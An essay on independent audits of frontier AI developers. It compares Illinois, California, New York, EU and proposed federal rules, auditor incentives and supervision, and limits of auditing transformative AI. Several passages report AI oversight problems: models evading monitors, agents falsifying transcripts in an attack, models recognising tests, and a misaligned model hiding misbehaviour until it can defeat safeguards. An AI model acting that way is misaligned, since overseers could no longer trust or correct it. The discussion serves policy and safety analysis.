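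If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This power was missing in the example of a developer that wants to keep using a model which evades its monitors. But the bill counts a catastrophic risk as imminent only if it is "present or impending", and the IVO or the Secretary might decide that a model which occasionally evades its monitors doesn't qualify. The developer could then disagree with the IVO's recommendations and keep using the model, unless later regulations made the recommended changes compulsory.

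The table summarises what each text requires.

| Law or code | Who needs an audit | Against what | Auditor and payment | Who sees the report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer's own framework and the act's disclosure rules | The developer chooses and pays | The developer; the state and public see a redacted copy | Fines if the attorney general sues over a violation |
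| California SB 813 | Nobody | Standards the state will identify | The assessed company can choose and pay a designated IVO | The law doesn't require publication | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | A registered auditor, which the audited company may pay | The audited company | None for the company under this law |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
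| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models may pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | The risks the developer must assess | The developer appoints an evaluator, normally at its own expense | The AI Office | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large developers | The developer's own framework | The developer chooses and pays | The developer and government; the public sees a redacted copy | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation |
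| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer hires a licensed IVO | The developer and government; the public sees a redacted copy | The Secretary can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In 2023 they proposed what they call a regulatory market, and they have since updated the proposal. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, which can set detailed rules and penalise developers that break them. A regulator whose clients cause too many accidents loses its licence.

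Competition is supposed to make regulation better and cheaper. Suppose one private regulator requires 500 hours of paperwork, and another develops an automatic test that catches the same faults in a day. Developers will prefer the second, and the public is no less safe. A government department has less reason to invent that test because developers can't switch to another regulator. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, arguing that IVOs would let oversight "evolve as fast as the technology".

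The theory works best where the government can measure the outcome. It can count car crashes, and would soon notice a regulator whose clients crash too often. Catastrophes from AI are much harder to count. Suppose the government wants each developer to have less than a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year. By the rule of three, confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years with six developers. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators on something else, such as whether they find known faults.

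### What developers get in return

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, promotes a voluntary version. According to Scholl, a critic of the proposal, the government would set outcome-based standards and license IVOs. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from an IVO, and in return would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that IVOs could keep the facts about a model separate from political decisions about what to do. Scholl doubts this because vaccines have become a political fight even though they are safe.

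He also notes that Fathom left out the private regulator's power to impose penalties. An IVO that disapproves of a developer could refuse the certificate, but would then lose the developer's fees.

Protection from lawsuits could be worth a lot to a developer. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a $5 billion claim, and a 60 per cent chance of losing in court if it does. Its expected loss is $60 million a year. If a certificate creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, cutting its chance of losing to 30 per cent, the certificate saves it an expected $30 million a year. But weakening the threat of lawsuits also increases the danger to the public. The public benefits only if the IVO's checks reduce the danger by more than this increase, so a certificate from a lenient IVO would leave people worse off than no scheme.

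California considered a bargain of this kind. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in January, names Fathom as the bill's source. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary, describes an early version that might have protected developers when someone sued over a certified model. Later versions dropped more of the original plan. The version in the California Assembly's *SB 813* still had a state commission and let IVOs assess models against both state law and an "advanced safety standard".

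The enacted law has none of these features. An audit under its standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and a developer could probably have shown a court a good audit without the law. The law avoids giving developers legal protection in exchange for a weak certificate, but it also gives them little reason to seek an audit unless customers or insurers start asking for one.

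### Scholl's objection

Scholl thinks a market of verifiers will put speed and cost ahead of safety. His argument depends on three premises.

The first is that developers choose their verifier and want as little oversight as possible. Customers may not correct this, because neither they nor the developer would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe.

Scholl's second premise is that the penalties for bad verification come too late and are too small. He thinks the rating agencies were lenient before 2008 because a penalty might take a decade to arrive and wouldn't threaten their survival, while a strict agency lost business immediately. To illustrate the effect of delay with invented numbers, suppose a lenient certificate earns an IVO $5 million but has a 50 per cent chance of eventually costing it $20 million. If the IVO discounts future money at 15 per cent a year and the penalty would come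 after one year, the expected cost today is $8.7 million (0.5 × 20 ÷ 1.15), so the IVO does better by being strict. If the penalty would come after ten years, the expected cost today is only $2.5 million (0.5 × 20 ÷ 1.15^10), so it does better by being lenient.

The third premise is that verifiers compete for developers' business. A strict IVO would therefore lose clients to a lenient one, and those that stayed in business would do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

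The evidence on credit ratings and car inspections supports the first and third premises. The second depends more on how the government supervises IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, without waiting for a catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it might also encourage them to list every fault they can imagine, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

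But the bill would weaken another penalty by making a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some immunity is arguably reasonable, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor and few would accept the work without protection. Under this rule, though, an IVO that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation but would not have to pay damages.

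### Three ways to answer it

Random assignment would remove the first premise, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment can work. Scholl replies that it would also end the competition meant to improve the science of testing. An IVO that gets the same number of clients whatever it does has no commercial reason to invent a better test.

This is a good objection to a simple lottery, but the government could give better IVOs more of the work. Suppose it plants faults in test models, and three IVOs find 15, 10 and 5 of them. It could then assign half of the developers to the first, a third to the second and a sixth to the last. The IVOs would still compete, but to impress the government rather than the developers. They might become too specialised in finding planted faults, so the government would have to keep changing the faults it plants.

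Pooled fees would stop a developer from using payment to reward leniency, provided the fund also chose the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first members together and provide the initial money. This would be quick, but the Forum represents the industry that the assessors would judge. Having a non-profit run the fund would help avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors could report interference.

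Inspecting the verifiers' work would lead to earlier penalties for leniency. If a supervisor repeated some of their tests within a few months, a lenient verifier could no longer count on collecting ten years of fees before anyone noticed.

No enacted law assigns auditors at random or pools audit fees. Illinois makes developers share the cost of the state agency that administers its act, but each developer still pays its own auditor. California comes closest to overseeing the auditors themselves. Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. This oversight depends on complaints, however. The audited company sees the report first but has little reason to complain that it was too lenient, so the most useful complaints would probably come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from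 retaliation.

### A supervisor for AI auditors

Brundage's proposal for an AI version of the PCAOB, the American body that inspects financial auditors, would make such checks routine. The new body would accredit AI auditors and set standards for their work, such as how many attempts to give a model or how to treat cheating. Its inspectors would read the auditor's files, ask why it left out certain records, and repeat some of the tests. A careless auditor could face a fine or lose its accreditation. A levy on developers could pay for this.

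The industry's small size would make supervision easier. If six developers each received two reports a year, the supervisor could inspect all 12, while the PCAOB can examine only a fraction of the audits it oversees. But the inspectors would need access to the same secrets as the auditors and would come from the same small pool of experts. If most inspectors had worked for the auditors they inspect, or hoped to later, the supervisor would have the same kind of conflict of interest it was meant to address.

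The FRONTIER Act would give much of this job to the Under Secretary, who could license IVOs, read their unredacted reports and order another assessment to check their findings. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry and had enough staff to meet demand. But the Under Secretary would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, so supervision could change with the administration. Recent events at the PCAOB show that a separate board doesn't fully prevent this. An AI supervisor would be harder to weaken if it were funded by a fixed levy and its members served long, staggered terms, although Congress could still change the law.

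### When the state enforces the rules itself

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier AI law, relies on the state instead of an auditor. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The state learns about problems from the developers' own reports, from whistleblowers and from outsiders who read what the companies publish.

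The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early example of how this might work. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, which OpenAI denied. Such an accusation could now lead to a lawsuit, whereas a company that ignored its own framework before the law took effect risked only embarrassment.

An attorney general has important advantages over an auditor. The developer can't choose or replace the attorney general, who can demand documents and question people under oath. A court can also settle what an ambiguous rule means, which OpenAI and its critics couldn't do by arguing in public. But a case usually starts after the suspected violation and can take years. It also depends on someone noticing the problem. Outsiders could suspect a breach at OpenAI only because the company had published both its framework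 and an account of the model. They would have had much less evidence if the model had stayed inside the company.

A mandatory audit could give the attorney general a better starting point. In Illinois, the auditor will have to describe every material departure from the framework and sign the report. But if the auditor misses a departure or plays it down, the company can answer a later lawsuit with a clean report from an auditor it chose.

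## Why transformative AI is a harder case for auditors

Audits could work reasonably well for the AI systems of 2026 and still fail for transformative AI. The first serious accident might cause irreversible harm, and developers may build transformative AI largely with other AI, faster than auditors can follow. Some developers would probably refuse audits. Even if every developer passed one, society could still suffer from their combined actions, and a weak audit might make people less willing to demand anything better.

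### Learning from disasters

Many inspection systems became strict only after people had died or lost a lot of money. In the United States, drug makers didn't need approval to sell a new medicine until after 1937, when sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Brundage and colleagues also mention thalidomide, which led to tougher rules on proving that drugs work, and a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon, which helped raise air safety standards. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed.

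If AI auditors also learn mainly from failures, they may learn too late, because the first big failure of transformative AI may leave nobody able to apply the lesson. An epidemic, or a misaligned system that has copied itself onto computers around the world, can't be recalled like a faulty toaster. Auditors would therefore have to prevent such failures while their methods are still immature.

The history isn't entirely discouraging. Some federal certification of American aviation began in 1926 with support from industry leaders, who thought aeroplanes would never reach their full commercial potential without it. But the rules became much stricter only after later crashes.

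A better reply is that auditors can learn from near-misses, as investigators do in aviation. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards fail at once, and each fails independently one time in 20. In 8,000 dangerous situations, all three would fail once on average, and exactly two would fail about 57 times (8,000 × 3 × 0.05² × 0.95). People would probably see dozens of near-misses before the first catastrophe.

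The Hugging Face attack was arguably a near-miss of this kind. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards, but it had let the test continue despite earlier warnings, so a near-miss is useful only if somebody investigates it properly. Requiring AI developers to report incidents, as airlines must, and holding the independent investigations METR has proposed would give auditors much more to learn from.

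The calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. A misaligned model that can plan ahead might behave well until it could defeat all three, leaving no near-misses to study. Auditors can therefore learn a lot from experience about careless mistakes but little about deliberate deception by an AI system. To study deception, they would have to stage the failures themselves, as METR did when one of its researchers posed as a misbehaving model inside Anthropic.

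### Risk between two audits

The Illinois law will require one audit a year. If AI does much of the work of building AI, a developer's best model could improve greatly between two audits, and the developer may use that model internally long before telling anyone outside. An auditor could correctly pass the developer in January, and serious harm could happen before the next audit the following January.

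Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Every row of the table except the last comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The last comes from a September post that Mint describes in *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, as a share of code added to the company's codebase | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | The method for attributing code to Claude has gaps |
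| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' output compared with having no AI | About 4 times, by the median estimate of 130 staff in March 2026 | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 52 times in April 2026, up from 3 times in May 2025 | People set the goal, and real training runs wouldn't speed up as much |
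| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher | 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course; when the researcher's choice was good, models did better only about 20% of the time |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | People still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |

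"Leads" here means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. The scale is unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels. Anthropic said Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area it measured.

Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026), so it had a financial reason to make its AI look impressive. Some critics also doubt that AI will soon be able to build its own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. But METR, which had access to internal data, also estimated that Anthropic's development had about doubled in speed, so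 the acceleration is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

According to Anthropic's June account, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a model could complete 12-hour tasks at one yearly audit, its successor could complete 96-hour tasks at the next (12 × 2³). Even with an audit every six months, task length would grow almost threefold between audits.

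Auditors could instead test when something changes, rather than on fixed dates. UK AISI suggests testing a model during training if it beats the previous best on general tests, then retesting after a significant change to the system, such as a new tool, or after outside advances that might give users new abilities. Between these tests, automatic monitors could track what the developer's AI agents do.

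Anthropic already has such monitors. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those reach a person.

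That last step depends heavily on how well the software ranks the transcripts. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week show serious misbehaviour. If the ranking were no better than chance, people would see one of them about every two years (20 × 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 a week), whereas with an excellent ranking they would see all 20 every week. An auditor could test the ranking by secretly planting bad transcripts and counting how many reach a person.

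Auditors will need AI to do most of this reading, and they can't yet trust it very far. Anthropic estimated that an automatic review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That would have been useful, since its engineers had missed those bugs, but two-thirds would still have got through. Adding a second, equally good AI reviewer would raise the share caught to about 56 per cent if the two made independent mistakes (1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56), but wouldn't raise it at all if they missed the same bugs.

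An auditor who uses Claude to check Anthropic probably has this problem. Using a rival's model would help, but Anthropic wouldn't want its confidential transcripts sent to a competitor. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on Anthropic's computers, but that model may be less capable than the one it is checking.

Models that recognise tests are a problem for AI auditors too. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can recognise tests with high reliability. AI auditors can run far more tests than people can, but this helps little if the model recognises them all. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months from scheming well enough to undermine an audit. In July, some of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack falsified their transcripts, though only in small and obvious ways.

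Even with a perfect monitor, people would still need time to decide what to do about a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act's normal procedure, three weeks could pass between a report and the verifier's verdict on the developer's response. In that time, 30,000 agents would do 630,000 agent-days of work. Continuous monitoring would help much more if the developer had agreed beforehand to pause certain work as soon as a particular alarm went off.

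### Developers that stay outside

Developers that refuse audits may gain ground on those that accept them, and the world's risk depends on every developer. Suppose six developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.4 per cent (1 − 0.98^6). If audits halve the risk at four of the developers, the total falls to 7.7 per cent. But if the other two take the lead and their risk doubles to 4 per cent each, the total rises to 11.5 per cent, about the same as without audits.

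These numbers are invented, but plenty of developers might stay outside an auditing scheme. Brundage and colleagues name China as a country that produces a lot of frontier AI but lags on outside assessment, and admit that their proposal mostly assumes a developed, Western country. They also point to Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise releasing products and so has few customers who could demand an audit. Apollo Research argues that specialists who review training runs for signs of scheming can spread the cost of their research across several developers only if such outside reviews become normal.

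An auditor can review the decision to release an open-weight model, but after the release anyone can remove the model's safeguards or train it further on a private computer. Brundage and colleagues deal mainly with models whose weights stay secret, and say that only part of their approach applies to open-weight models.

The most ambitious reply is that audits could become good enough to support an agreement between countries. Governments are unlikely to let rivals search their leading AI companies, but they might accept independent auditors as intermediaries. Each country would then be more willing to slow down, because it could check that the others had too. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

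Anthropic has explained why a coordinated pause in AI development would be hard to achieve. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly kept going could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for other technologies, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic notes that the equipment and trust they relied on took decades to build.

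An auditor who wanted to satisfy a suspicious government would need AAL-4, the highest assurance level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade". They suggest the following methods:

- Several audit teams, chosen separately, examine the company without relying on each other's work.
- Inspectors visit data centres and interview staff at short notice.
- AI chips produce signed evidence of how their owners have configured them, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering.
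- Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power.

Each country would worry that inspectors might steal its secrets, since the records that prove compliance also tend to show how a company builds its models. Cryptography may help. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and later use a mathematical method called a *zero-knowledge proof* to show, for example, that the model had certain properties, without revealing its weights or anything else about it. A device called a data diode could let a few agreed measurements out of a data centre without letting any commands in.

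None of this is ready for frontier models. Researchers have run mutually confidential tests on small models, but zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computing power to use at scale. Brundage and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that the two highest levels would cost each company several million dollars a year. This is cheap for a developer worth hundreds of billions, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

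Audits strict enough to verify a treaty would still leave some gaps. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a country that never signed the treaty could use them. Nobody can take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Auditors could make an agreement verifiable, but governments would first have to want one, and they would have to decide how to respond if an auditor caught a country cheating.

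### Harms that no single company causes

Audits examine one company at a time, and some harms could occur even if every company passed. Suppose six honest developers each sell a reliable system that lets customers do the same work with fewer people. Millions could lose their jobs without any developer breaking a rule. Each developer might also cut its testing by a week because its rivals had. One might gain enormous power simply by building the best model first.

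Brundage and colleagues leave such *structural risks* out of their design. Their examples are people gradually losing skills, the economy being transformed, and society depending so much on AI that a power cut becomes much more dangerous. They don't list races between companies or the concentration of power, although both concerns appear elsewhere in their argument. They hope, for example, that audits can calm races between countries.

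The categories covered every case involving frontier AI and serious harm among the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. This is good evidence that the categories describe the accidents people report, but weak evidence that structural risks are small. A slow fall in wages, for example, has no date and no obvious culprit, so people are unlikely to report it as an incident.

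Auditors could still collect evidence that other institutions need. Brundage and colleagues don't oppose audits of structural risks, and think companies could usefully disclose more about them. If auditors reported that the typical time for testing a new model had fallen from 30 days to 12 across six developers, legislators would see a race even though no company had broken its own policy. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same automation index and have third parties validate it. That would show whether the whole industry was speeding up. Auditors could also check how much computing power each company devotes to safety. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety.

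Part of the danger from concentrated power is also visible inside a company. An auditor could ask who can give instructions to all 30,000 of a developer's agents, and whether anyone else would notice a secret instruction. These are ordinary questions about internal controls, like asking who can approve a payment.

An auditor who finds that AI developers are racing each other has no standard under which to fail any of them. Competition authorities can break up companies, and governments can tax them or support people who lose their jobs. Auditors can't do any of this, but they can give these institutions better figures.

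### Do weak audits replace stronger rules?

A weak audit could be worse than none. It may reassure politicians that they don't need to pass a law, even when that law would have done more for safety than the audit. Scholl makes a similar objection to licensed verifiers, which he expects to compete on speed and cost.

People can use independent evaluators as an argument against regulating AI companies, whatever the evaluators themselves want. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for government regulation and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. That month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe. Trump might well have rejected new rules anyway, so the episode doesn't prove that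 evaluators prevented any.

Audits may also speed up the adoption of AI. Brundage and colleagues consider this a benefit, because customers and investors will adopt a system more confidently if they can trust it. It is a benefit if the audit is accurate, but wider use can raise total harm even when each use becomes safer. If an audit leads a developer to make each use of its system 20 per cent less risky, and the good report leads people to use it 50 per cent more, total expected harm rises by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). The value of the extra use may justify that increase when the worst outcome is a bug, but is unlikely to when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

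Supporters can answer that weak audits help produce the experienced people and evidence that regulation needs. A government that wants to inspect AI companies in 2030 will need staff who have done something similar before. Legislators can also learn what they can realistically demand from early, voluntary practices on access and disclosure. Boiler inspection developed this way. Private insurers sent inspectors for decades before Massachusetts wrote detailed rules.

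Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger too, and warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits. They also cite polling that suggests Americans prefer AI testing by independent experts to direct testing by the government. This preference could help auditors gain public support, or make it easier for politicians to leave the testing to auditors.

The number of audits can't show whether they help to build regulation or displace it, because both sides expect more of them. The best evidence will be what happens after an auditor reports a serious problem or says that it lacked the access to reach a conclusion. If audits help to build regulation, we would expect legislators to cite these reports when they write stricter rules, and public agencies to start hiring experienced auditors. If audits displace regulation, we would expect companies and politicians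 to cite the existence of auditors when they oppose a bill, and these reports to change neither the law nor release dates.

Developers could help test whether audits speed up deployment by filing their planned release dates and safeguards with a regulator before each audit. If they then mostly released their models earlier than planned, or with fewer safeguards, the audits would be doing harm. Researchers could also compare Illinois with New York, which has a frontier AI law but doesn't require audits, and see which state tightens its other rules first. Two states are too few for a firm conclusion, and the first audits under the Illinois law aren't due until 2028.
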